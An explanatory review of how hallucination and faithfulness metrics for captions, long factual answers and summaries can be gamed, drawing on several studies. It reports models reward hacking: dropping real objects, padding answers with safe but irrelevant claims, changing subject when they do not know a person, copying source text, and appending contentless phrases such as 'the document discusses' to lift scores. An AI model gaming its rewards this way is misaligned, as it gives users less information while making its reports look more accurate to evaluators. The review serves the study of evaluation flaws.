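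Those repeats affect the score because CHAIRi, as researchers usually compute it, counts every mention. A caption that mentions a real dog four times and an imaginary cat once has a rate of 1/5, but the rate would be 1/2 if each object counted once. Even in the base model, 26.4 percent of the distinct objects were hallucinated, against 14.4 percent of the mentions. Captioners evidently repeat real objects more than imaginary ones, which nearly halves the reported rate. Controlling for word count doesn't reveal the omission either. Matching the base model to the trained ones by length reproduced at most 22 percent of the three models' gains on the same images.

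The base model's caption of the same image named nearly half of the real object categories that the three trained models missed. Most of the losses came late in the description. The trained models dropped 3 to 7 percent of the real categories from the first third of the base model's list and 36 to 51 percent from the last third.

Lee also ran a test close to the grounding test described earlier. Each model scored the object words in a fixed caption, first with the right image and then with a different one. Only RLAIF-V, which learned from another AI model's feedback, showed a large image-dependent preference for real objects over hallucinated ones. CHAIR-DPO did not, though its hallucination rate was nearly as low.

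Methods that don't train the captioner show a similar pattern. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that change how a captioner picks words or processes the image. Recall tended to fall along with hallucination, which they call "risk suppression". The correlation between recall and CHAIRs, a hallucination rate, was 0.73, but it rests on few data points because there were only six methods and a baseline for each model. Two of the six methods preserved recall, and both came from the research group that ran the evaluation. On a separate test of fine-grained perception, only two of 18 combinations of model and method gained more than one point and most lost accuracy, which suggests that the methods generally don't help captioners use the image better.

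### Do benchmarks catch the omission?

Designers of caption benchmarks have known about this problem for years. *HallE-Control* (2023) introduced CCEval, which uses GPT-4 to match objects and reports coverage, average caption length and average number of objects alongside the hallucination rate. It gives every model the same request for a detailed description to encourage captions of similar size, but doesn't enforce this.

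*AMBER* (2023), a benchmark with 1,004 annotated images, also reports coverage, which it calls Cover. However, its single combined score leaves Cover out. The AMBER Score averages 1 − CHAIR on captions with F1 on a set of yes/no questions. On Lee's figures, CHAIR-DPO lowered AMBER's CHAIR from 7.5 to 3.1 percent and Cover from 51.8 to 46.6. The first change adds about 2.2 points to the AMBER Score, and the second subtracts nothing. (AMBER's CHAIR also averages the rate caption by caption, while the COCO version pools all mentions, so the two numbers aren't comparable.)

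Xing and colleagues limit the effect of length by testing at 64 and 512 tokens, but a captioner can still mention fewer objects within those limits. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (2024) checks captions more broadly, with about 50 multiple-choice questions for each image that a language model must answer from the caption alone. A caption therefore loses points for omitting any detail that a question asks about, including details outside COCO's 80 categories. Lee's matching by recall is stricter in another way, because it compares error rates only between captioners that cover equally much. Recall also needs another measure alongside it, because a model can shift both precision and recall on CHAIR by changing how much it writes, as *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out.

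Papers from 2025 and 2026 vary in what they report alongside CHAIR. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) gives precision, recall, F1 and caption length. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) gives recall, and *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) gives AMBER's Cover. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) adds F1 and marks some CHAIR scores as potentially unreliable. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) is unusually explicit about the drawbacks of its method, which shortened captions from 61.1 to 29.6 words and lowered recall from 0.78 to 0.70. The paper therefore doesn't present the lower CHAIR as a general improvement in captions.

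Other papers don't report enough to show whether captions with fewer hallucinations also cover less of the image. The main CHAIR tables in *HIME* (2026) and *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) pair the hallucination rates with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference caption and is at best an indirect check on coverage. *PruneHal* (2025) uses three of AMBER's four caption metrics and omits Cover, the one that measures coverage. *Poison as Cure* (2025) computes CHAIR on responses of at most 30 characters, the length of "A woman is talking on a phone."

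Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows why recall matters, but even they report it for only some of their results. They give no recall figures for the six earlier methods they compare with their own, or for their follow-up runs on LLaVA and on a second dataset.

### Why cut instead of pad?

None of these studies tests why captioners cut when a text model might pad. What follows is inference from the scoring rules.

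A text model can always add more filler claims, but a captioner scored by CHAIR has few to add. CHAIR counts only mentions of 80 object categories, so a sentence about the calm atmosphere can't dilute an error. To dilute one, the captioner must mention another object that is in the image, and Lee's figures imply that a COCO image contains only about three of the listed categories. The first mention of a real object is also what the reader wants, so this "padding" is better coverage.

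Nguyen and colleagues define their reward over the *set* of objects in a caption, so mentioning a dog a second time earns no extra reward. The usual CHAIRi counts repeated mentions. The captions that Lee studied often repeat objects, but so do the base model's. It is unclear whether preference training on CHAIR increases repetition or leaves it unchanged.

Omission has no such obstacles. The doubtful objects come late in the caption, so a captioner can avoid many of them by stopping early or returning to what it has already described. As its precision improves, the bar described earlier for mentioning an object rises and excludes still more objects.

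The process may have gone further under the CHAIR reward. With about three categories per image, a caption that correctly named just one would typically have a recall of about a third. Recall was only 20.6 percent, which suggests that many captions named no listed object correctly, and perhaps mentioned no listed objects at all. CHAIRi is 0/0 for a caption that mentions none, and Nguyen and colleagues give no rule for that case. If their code treats such a caption as free of hallucinations, a paragraph that described only light and mood would earn the maximum reward of 1.

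If this explanation is right, a reward that counted every noun and every repeated mention should lead the same captioner to write longer, more repetitive captions and to omit fewer objects.

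## What do long answers look like when precision is the reward?

If captioners leave objects out partly because they have little to pad with, models that write long answers should pad more, though they can also leave things out.

### Trivial text scores above 80 percent

Jiang and colleagues warned in 2024 that a model can raise its factual precision with two tricks. It can say things that are true of almost anybody, or it can keep rephrasing the fact it is most confident about. When describing the French footballer Adil Rami, for example, it can write sentences such as "Adil Rami has certain abilities" or say in about twenty different ways that he plays football.

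To find out what such text would score, they wrote examples of both kinds for five people and prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write more in the same style for hundreds of others. They then fine-tuned two models on the results, Mistral itself and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. Both learned to answer an ordinary request for a biography in the new style:

| Biographies | FActScore precision (%) | SAFE precision (%) |
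|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 36.0 |

Mistral gained 29 points on FActScore by no longer saying anything informative. It also gained 23 points on SAFE, even though SAFE has a step meant to discard irrelevant claims. GPT-2's trivial biographies beat Mistral's normal ones on both scores. GPT-2's repetitive biographies did badly, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before repeating it can raise its score.

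The gain was smaller where there were fewer errors to dilute. On entertainment topics, Mistral's normal answers already scored 81.5 percent and its trivial ones 88.7. On medical questions, the two kinds of answers scored nearly the same.

Padding could also hide errors that somebody had put there on purpose. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, rewrote about half of the supported claims to make them false, and appended sentences from the fine-tuned models. With fewer than ten added sentences, the corrupted biographies overtook the clean ones. (Their proposed repair is a filter that keeps only distinct, informative claims.)

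These models learned to write trivia from examples made for that purpose. The experiment therefore shows that an empty, high-scoring style exists and is easy to learn, but not that reinforcement learning on precision would produce it.

### Training on precision

The most direct evidence on that question comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. First, they sampled ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, kept the one with the highest precision, and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. Then they ran GRPO on about 4,000 more questions, with four answers to each and this reward:

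S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

S/(T + 1) is the smoothed precision described earlier, and λ log(1 + S) is a detail bonus that grows with the number of supported claims. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the base model's own answer, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer in the wrong format scores −1 whatever it contains. Setting λ or μ to zero removes the corresponding term, so comparing runs with and without a term gives an idea of its effect.

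They tested the models on six sets of questions that require long factual answers. LongFact asks for several paragraphs about a specific object or concept, and Biography, like FActScore, asks for life stories. FAVA, AlpacaFact and FactBench-Hard contain more varied requests for information. Factory-Hard contains difficult questions on which even very large models have low precision. They used VeriScore to measure precision and count claims, and GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, to compare each answer with the base model's. A win rate of 50 percent in this comparison means the two models' answers were equally good.

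The averages over the six sets are below. The total is the sum of the supported and unsupported claims.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported | Unsupported | Total | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.6 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 40.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision + detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 48.8 | 36.9 |
| Precision + judge (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 39.8 | 54.4 |
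| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 61.2 | 45.7 |

With precision as the only reward, unsupported claims fell by more than half and supported claims rose by 28 percent. But the answers won only 43.5 percent of comparisons with the base model's, a problem that the factuality results alone don't show.

Adding the small detail bonus improved precision and detail again but lowered the win rate to 36.9 percent. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that general statements that were correct but less pertinent to the question had inflated the precision and detail scores. Length bias probably doesn't explain the low win rate, because judge models tend to favor longer answers and these answers made more claims than the base model's.

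The bonus looks too small to have caused all of this. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, about what the precision-only model wrote, one more supported claim adds about 0.0003 through the bonus and 0.0064 through the precision term, some twenty times as much. The bonus only lowers the chance of being right that a claim needs to be worth adding from 73 percent to 72 percent. Most of the incentive to pad was already in the precision term. Part of the difference between the two runs may also be chance, and the table has no error bars to help check this.

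One answer from the early experiments shows both padding and omission. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, that details of his work were not readily available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It left out nearly everything about Wildes that could be wrong and filled the space with a large number of safe, correct facts about immigration law.

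### How much does the judge help?

Adding the judge term to the precision reward raised the win rate from 43.5 to 54.4 percent, while lowering precision by only 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model.

The judge's approval adds 0.1 to the reward, much more than a single filler claim does. In an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, a model would need about 24 filler claims certain to be supported to make up for losing that approval. But a larger detail bonus can outweigh it. Raising λ to 0.1 increased supported claims to 44.2 and brought the win rate back below 50 percent.

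An answer can also contain a fair amount of padding and still win the comparison. On Factory-Hard, the main model, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 20.2 supported claims per answer at 54.8 percent precision. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, averaged 10.9 at 22.3 percent. The smaller model probably doesn't know twice as much about difficult questions. Leaving out doubtful claims could explain its higher precision but not its higher count, so it was more likely making general statements that are easy to confirm. On biographies, where the task is to give facts about one person, DeepSeek-V3 made 24.0 supported claims and the smaller model made 14.8.

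Chen and colleagues print one pair of answers in full, about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The base model made up a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits, and it listed the philosopher W. V. O. Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model dropped such details and added the hospital's address, which is an improvement. But it gave both the address and the founding date twice, and it mentioned that the hospital has "a broad spectrum of medical specialties."

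Nobody checked these results by hand, because human verification of long answers is expensive. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the test scores. Chen and colleagues ran it with a different model for each, which reduces the risk that training merely exploited one model's mistakes. But this doesn't fix weaknesses in VeriScore's method, such as giving full credit to irrelevant claims.

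### Do the answers get shorter or longer?

In Chen and colleagues' table, the model trained only for precision made more supported claims than the base model. This seems to conflict with their warning that training on factuality alone teaches a model to write much shorter, less detailed answers.

This is partly because the table leaves out the first stage of training. After the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten answers, its average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, and its total fell to roughly 30. Those answers were selected for plain precision, without smoothing, so this stage fits the warning well. The GRPO runs presumably all started from this model, with its shorter answers. The precision-only run then brought the total back up to 40, still below the base model's 46. Chen and colleagues' plot of answer length during GRPO shows a steep climb at first, then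 a leveling off.

The smoothed denominator helps explain why GRPO didn't continue the shortening, since it gives a higher score to the longer of two equally precise answers. An answer with one claim, which is supported, scores 0.5, and an answer with two claims, both supported, scores 0.67. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.73, even though it is less precise.

Smoothing can't be the whole explanation, though. Three flawless claims would score 0.75, so a very short answer could still have outscored longer ones. Smoothing also adds little reward for extending an already long answer. Going from 30 claims to 40 at a constant 70 percent precision raises the score by less than 0.006.

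The rest probably depends on which answers the model happens to try. A model that usually makes 30 claims will almost never write a three-claim answer in four attempts, so GRPO can rarely reinforce one. It will often write answers that differ by a few safe sentences, and each added safe sentence raises the score if the answer contains errors. Training can then move step by step toward longer and safer answers, even though a much shorter one would score higher. Chen and colleagues don't report a run with the unsmoothed fraction, which would be the obvious test.

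A different reward can instead make answers much shorter. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* used a main reward of 1 if every claim was right and 0 otherwise, so an extra claim could never raise it. One model's biographies shrank from 16.6 claims to 5.2.

Controlling length doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on the pairs described earlier, in which the more precise answer had to be about as long as the other. Precision reached 67.8 percent and supported claims recovered to 25.7, but the win rate was only 37.8 percent. A model can become more precise without writing less by replacing doubtful details with safe generalities. That would explain the low win rate, although the experiment doesn't test it.

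### Five methods on the same model

Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods on the Llama model that Chen and colleagues had used, and compared them on biographies and on Alpaca-Fact, a set of general instructions that call for facts. They call Chen and colleagues' method FactGRPO. FLAME trains on pairs ranked by S/T. FactAlign labels whole answers as desirable or undesirable by their F1 and also labels individual sentences. KnowRL and FAITH use rewards designed for short factual questions, so they are less direct tests of what a precision reward does to long answers.

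Amatya and colleagues also had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the request. The "filtered" columns give precision after they filtered out the irrelevant claims:

| Model | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision (%) | Filtered (%) | Alpaca-Fact precision (%) | Filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
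| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

FAITH has the highest biography precision in the table because it hardly answers. Its average biography is three words long, compared with 274 for the untrained model. The relevance filter doesn't correct for this, and FAITH's filtered precision is still significantly higher than the untrained model's. FAITH's biographies were already three words long after its first stage, which trains the model to imitate short answers to quiz-style questions, so training on a fraction didn't cause the short biographies.

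None of the other methods significantly improved precision on either set, before or after filtering. FactGRPO had a small but significant gain in filtered F1 on biographies, but this gain depends on the constant used to calculate recall.

### How common is the filler?

The methods that answered at length each produced 178 to 223 biographies out of 490 (36 to 46 percent) with at least one supported but irrelevant claim. FAITH produced one. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the precision of the long-answer models by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact.

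These drops are an upper limit. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the relevance labels. Where they agreed with each other, the labeling model was correct on 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed, so nearly half of the removed claims in that sample may have belonged in the answer.

The untrained model's precision also fell after filtering, by 7 points on biographies and 13 on Alpaca-Fact, which means much of the filler can't come from factuality training. The evidence on FactGRPO is mixed. It lost the least of any long-answer model on biographies and the most on Alpaca-Fact, where it went from the highest precision to a tie for the lowest among those models. That would fit a model that pads when a request is open-ended, but FactGRPO's filtered precision on Alpaca-Fact wasn't significantly below the untrained model's.

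The incentive to pad is easier to establish. When Amatya and colleagues grouped FactGRPO's biographies by number of filler claims, the average reward rose with that number, both in a first run without the judge term and in a second run with it. FactGRPO's average biography has 10.1 supported claims out of 25.4, for a smoothed precision of 0.38. Adding five fillers that are certain to be supported would raise precision to 0.48, a gain equal to the reward for the judge's approval. In Chen and colleagues' more precise answers, the same gain takes about 24 fillers. The judge term is therefore weakest when the model's answers are least precise, because padding raises the reward most there.

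The clearest examples are about people the model didn't know. These come from the run without the judge term:

- For the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model admitted that it had no information and explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The precision term was 0.93.
- For a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84.
- For Alexandre Hohagen, it explained the origins of the first name and the surname, and scored 0.75.
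- For Rangi Te Kanawa, it switched to the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

All four scores are far above the 0.38 for a biography with average counts, and a judge's disapproval would have lowered each score by at most 0.1. Like the answer about Leon Wildes, each answer has a statement of limited knowledge followed by a change of subject. An honest "I don't know anything about this person" would have scored zero because it contains no claims to check.

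### What a tenth of the training can tell

Amatya and colleagues couldn't match the original training budget. Their FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about 11 percent of the original, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on Alpaca-Fact, compared with 21.2 and 19.5 in the published results. Supported claims fell slightly, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported an increase. Amatya and colleagues themselves say that the result is evidence about the effect of a tenth of the training, not about the method as a whole.

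The GRPO stage changed very little. The average training reward was 0.70 in the first 80 steps and 0.72 in the last 80. After the imitation stage alone, the model already made 10.3 supported claims per biography at 35.3 percent precision, almost the same as at the end. The habit of changing the subject may therefore have come from the imitation stage or from the base model. If it came from the imitation stage, the fraction could still be responsible, because that stage used the most precise of ten answers. The experiment can't separate these causes.

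The short run may also explain why the two studies got different results from the judge term. It raised the win rate by 11 points in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from adding it. The judge preferred their model's answers only about a third of the time, so the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had more success with the reward, at least on the original model. In *Only Say What You Know*, they used reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward, following Chen and colleagues, as a baseline for their own method. Averaged over five benchmarks, the F1 of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0. Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model, gained less than two points, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models lost slightly. These results suggest that the small gains in the reproduction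 partly reflect its short training, and that the large published gains may not carry over to other models. F1 here does not measure relevance, so padding could have raised the scores.

The reproduction has other limits. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They also had to replace some data and reward models that the original teams hadn't released.

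### Scoring every model with every reward

If training on each reward had improved what that reward measures, each model should at least score well on its own reward. Amatya and colleagues checked this by using all five rewards to score answers from the untrained model and four of the trained ones. They left out FAITH's answers because they were too short to compare.

Only FactAlign and FactGRPO scored higher than the untrained model under their own rewards. FLAME's answers scored 1.04 per thousand words under its own reward, compared with 1.13 for the untrained model's. Under the rewards of KnowRL and FAITH, FLAME's answers scored higher than the untrained model's, even though FLAME hadn't improved significantly on either long-answer set.

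FactGRPO scored highest under its own reward because of formatting more than factual accuracy. That reward gives −1 to any answer without the required format, and every answer from the other models lacked it. FactGRPO's own answers averaged only about 0.03, because 17 percent of its biographies and 40 percent of its Alpaca-Fact answers also lacked the format. Under the other four rewards, its answers scored lower than every other model's.

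Some of this disagreement comes from how Amatya and colleagues adjusted for length. They divided the rewards of FLAME, FactAlign and FAITH by the number of words. When the reward is a fraction such as S/T, doubling an answer's length while keeping its precision the same halves its adjusted score, so a low score per thousand words can mean only that the model wrote more.

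## How do faithfulness scores change summaries?

A summarizer needs no knowledge of a subject to write a sentence that a checker will accept, because it can copy one from the source text in its prompt. Researchers call a summary *faithful* if the source supports everything in it, whether or not the source is right. A copied sentence nearly always meets that standard, though it can mislead if it refers to someone as "he" and the summary omits the sentence that identified him.

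*FEQA* (2020) reported that *extractive* systems are largely faithful because they copy from the source. It also reported that factual errors become more frequent as sentences become more *abstractive*, meaning that they rephrase more.

### How a summary score becomes a fraction

Most summary scores rely on *entailment*. A text entails a sentence if a reader could infer it from the text. An entailment model estimates the probability that the source entails each sentence of the summary. A designer can then report the share of sentences that are entailed, or average the probabilities. A cruder score is the share of the summary's named entities (people, places, organizations) that appear in the source.

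Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, showed their annotators a news article about a school in Selsey, England, that was getting temporary buildings after a fire. Suppose a model summarizes it in two sentences: "The first temporary buildings have reached the fire-damaged school in Selsey. Sussex Police have arrested a man." The arrest is invented. The model then adds a sentence copied from the article, which mentions that the buildings previously housed staff and students from Bohunt School in Worthing. With made-up but plausible probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.99 for the three sentences, the scores are:

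| Score | Two sentences | With the copied sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences entailed | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Share of named entities found | 1/2 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Average sentence probability | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Is the whole summary entailed? | No | No |

All three fractions rise, and the false arrest is still there. Only the all-or-nothing question in the last row is immune to dilution.

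Summaries are short, however, so a model will often copy sentences from the source instead of rephrasing them. This can remove errors without adding filler. A copied sentence also passes the rough test of grounding described earlier, since it would change if the source changed. But the model then does less condensing and combining, which is what readers want a summary for.

### Are gains in faithfulness only gains in copying?

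Ladhak and colleagues measured copying by *coverage*, the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the source. Their main news dataset was Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from an article's first sentence. They sorted its training examples into four groups by coverage and fine-tuned a separate copy of BART, a 406-million-parameter model, on each group. These four control models had no special training for faithfulness, so they show how faithful a system becomes just by copying more. Three annotators then judged each system's summaries of 200 articles:

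| System | Coverage (%) | Faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Control, least copying | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Control, second group | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Control, third group | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Control, most copying | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| Trained on all the data | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 |
| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 |

Loss Truncation and DAE were recent methods for improving faithfulness. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model finds very hard to predict, and DAE trains only on the words that a checker considers factual. Both beat the model trained on all the data, and both copied more. A straight line between the two nearest controls gives about 87.8 percent at Loss Truncation's coverage and 87.5 at DAE's, so neither method did better than a control that copied equally much. (DAE did beat the controls on a second dataset, of how-to articles.)

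Ladhak and colleagues concluded that the improvements came mainly from copying. The Gigaword figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. Loss Truncation raised faithfulness by 3.8 points and coverage by 3.4, but in that part of the range the controls gain less than one point of faithfulness for the same increase in coverage. Something besides copying probably helped, perhaps the removal of bad training examples. Still, the figures show that a developer could have matched either method by training on examples that copy more.

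Their proposed selector takes one summary from each control model and chooses the least extractive one that a trained checker accepts. The chosen summaries copied much less than those from the model trained on all the data and were about as faithful. When human judgments replaced the checker, the chosen summaries were 98 percent faithful at a coverage of only 63.6. So the control models already produced faithful rephrasings for most articles, and the hard part was recognizing them.

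### Training on entailment

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used entailment as a reward. They started with T5 models that already wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from the XSum dataset. The articles entail only about a fifth of XSum's reference summaries, so a model that learns to imitate those summaries also learns to invent details.

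The reward, given at the end of each summary, was the logarithm of the probability that the article entails the whole summary. Since this isn't a fraction, adding a safe phrase shouldn't make up for an error. But copying from the article or saying less can still raise the reward. Roit and colleagues expected both, so they added a penalty for drifting from the original summarizer, like the one in the captioning experiment.

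Results for the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, were:

| Measure | Before | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, by the reward's own model (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Supported, by human raters (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Salient, by human raters (%) | 61.6 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap with the reference) | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Coverage (%) | 68.9 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
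| Average length (words) | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With the weak penalty, the entailment model's score rose by 31 points and the human rating by 29, so most of the gain seems real. The human raters were much stricter throughout. Of the 39 summaries they rejected from the weak-penalty model, 28 had a small invented detail, usually a name, number, place or job title that the article didn't mention. The entailment model had accepted most of the rejected summaries, and training can't remove errors that the reward doesn't detect.

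The model's coverage rose by six points, but it did not start copying whole passages. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that coverage rose because the model used fewer words of its own. The number of words per summary that don't appear in the article fell from about 6.7 to 4.4, while the number that do appear fell less, from about 15.0 to 13.3.

Omission was more common. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from the strong-penalty run whose entailment verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail. For example, a summary that said two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" later said only that they had been arrested. In 13, the model had replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts.

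Human raters nevertheless found the shorter summaries more salient and concise. This result may be specific to XSum, where many of the details were invented and readers lost little without them. On a dataset of Reddit posts, 94.1 percent of summaries already passed the entailment check before training. Training raised that figure to 99.4 percent and shortened the summaries by only about one word.

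Weakening the penalty changed the summaries a great deal, giving more entailment, shorter summaries and less similarity to the references. The two runs in the table also used different sampling temperatures (a setting for how random the word choices are), but Roit and colleagues varied the two settings separately as well and found the same pattern at either temperature. With identical settings, the 770-million and 11-billion-parameter models kept their summaries at roughly the original length, while the 220-million-parameter model's summaries became half as long as the references. One explanation they offer is that a larger original model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, which makes the penalty for drifting toward them larger.

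### Does copying return in longer answers?

Each of those summaries was a single sentence, which leaves little room for copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies long answers written from retrieved documents, where copying is the main problem. It reports that models hack faithfulness rewards by copying and that the common defenses only move the hack somewhere else. It also cites a 2024 result that a drift penalty doesn't prevent reward hacking when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors aren't especially rare. The penalty's success in Roit and colleagues' larger models may therefore not carry over to other scorers.

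*Copying Is Not Grounding* also cites a 2023 study of search engines that write answers, in which more precise citations went along with more copying and lower perceived usefulness. Another method from 2026, however, trains models to copy more so that they hallucinate less. This could help a reader who wants the exact wording of a contract but be worse for someone who wants ten documents condensed into a paragraph.

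Other rewards can also lead a model to drop content. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model summarized several kinds of data about a user, and one of the rewards was the probability that a predictor gave to the correct label. The summaries came to focus largely on the user's activities and included little from the other sources. Details that barely changed the prediction added almost nothing to that reward, so training did little to keep them in the summaries.

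### Appending a phrase with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether text with no factual content could raise a summary's score. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the top-scoring fifth of summaries under each metric. This led them to the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote an assertion, worded slightly differently for each metric, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." They scored each phrase alone and then at the end of real summaries.

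Four of the six metrics were easy to game: the entailment-based SummaC-Conv and three models trained for this kind of scoring, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrases alone scored on average more than 0.2 above the real summaries. Appending them to a summary raised its score by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. This gain was often larger than the score difference between summaries from small models such as Llama-7B and large ones such as GPT-4.

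Scores from ChatGPT-DA, which asks GPT-4o-mini for a rating, barely changed. But when Ramprasad and Wallace altered the source to contradict well-known facts, ChatGPT-DA rated an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in about 3 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent for unaltered sources. QuestEval, which works by asking and answering questions, wasn't among the metrics they found gameable, but its scores didn't change meaningfully after factual corrections either.

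These gains could come from dilution or from flaws in the scoring model, and one set of examples helps to separate them. If a metric averages over sentences, a one-sentence summary plus a phrase should score halfway between the two:

| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Plain average | Actual score together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
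| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The results for MiniCheck and UniEval match the average, as expected from dilution. Those for AlignScore and SummaC-Conv are well above it, so something else in the scoring must be adding to the effect, possibly the way these metrics combine scores for different parts of a text. Ramprasad and Wallace picked these examples by hand, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is.

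The scores in all four rows are also plainly wrong, because a phrase that makes no claim about the subject shouldn't score 0.93 or more. A better scoring model could fix that, but it couldn't fix dilution by copied sentences, whose high scores are correct. Ramprasad and Wallace also tested this kind of dilution by having a language model add an irrelevant source sentence to summaries that contained errors. Every metric except QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA gave the result a disproportionately high score, and in many cases the gain was as large as that from correcting the errors. Nobody trained a model on the metrics in these experiments, so they show that padding can raise the reward, but not how quickly a model would learn to pad during training.

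### What does a hallucination ranking leave out?

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detectors, runs a well-known public ranking of how often language models hallucinate in summaries. Each model summarizes the same articles, and Vectara's detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. A summary counts only once however many errors it has, as in CHAIRs for captions. Adding a safe sentence could lower the rate only by raising a summary's score from below 0.5 to at least 0.5. That would be possible if HHEM averages over sentences, which Ramprasad and Wallace didn't test.

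The rate also leaves out articles that a model declines to summarize, much as FActScore leaves out refusals, so Vectara publishes an answer rate alongside it. A copy of the original ranking from August 2025, kept by Ecosyste.ms, has these figures near the top:

| Model | Hallucination rate (%) | Answer rate (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finix-S1-32B | 0.6 | 99.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7 | 100.0 | 65.2 |
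| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 0.8 | 99.7 | 61.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.8 | 100.0 | 79.5 |
| Mockingbird-2-Echo | 0.9 | 100.0 | 74.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.1 | 89.5 | 73.2 |

The original ranking used about 1,000 articles. Kimi K2 summarized about 895 of them, and about ten of those summaries were flagged. It gave no summary for the other 105 or so. If it had summarized those too, and only ten had been flagged, its rate would have been 2.0 percent instead of 1.1. We can't tell from the figures why it declined, and refusing to summarize an unreadable article is sensible. But the other five models summarized nearly everything, so the articles were probably not the reason. The gap between 0.6 and 0.8 percent is about two summaries.

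Vectara replaced this dataset in late 2025 with 7,731 longer and harder articles, and rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3 percent, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6 percent. Vectara's chart of the top 25 includes only models that answer at least 95 percent of the time. This threshold excludes cases like Kimi K2's, but a model can still decline up to 386 articles, which is more than the roughly 255 flagged summaries behind a 3.3 percent rate.

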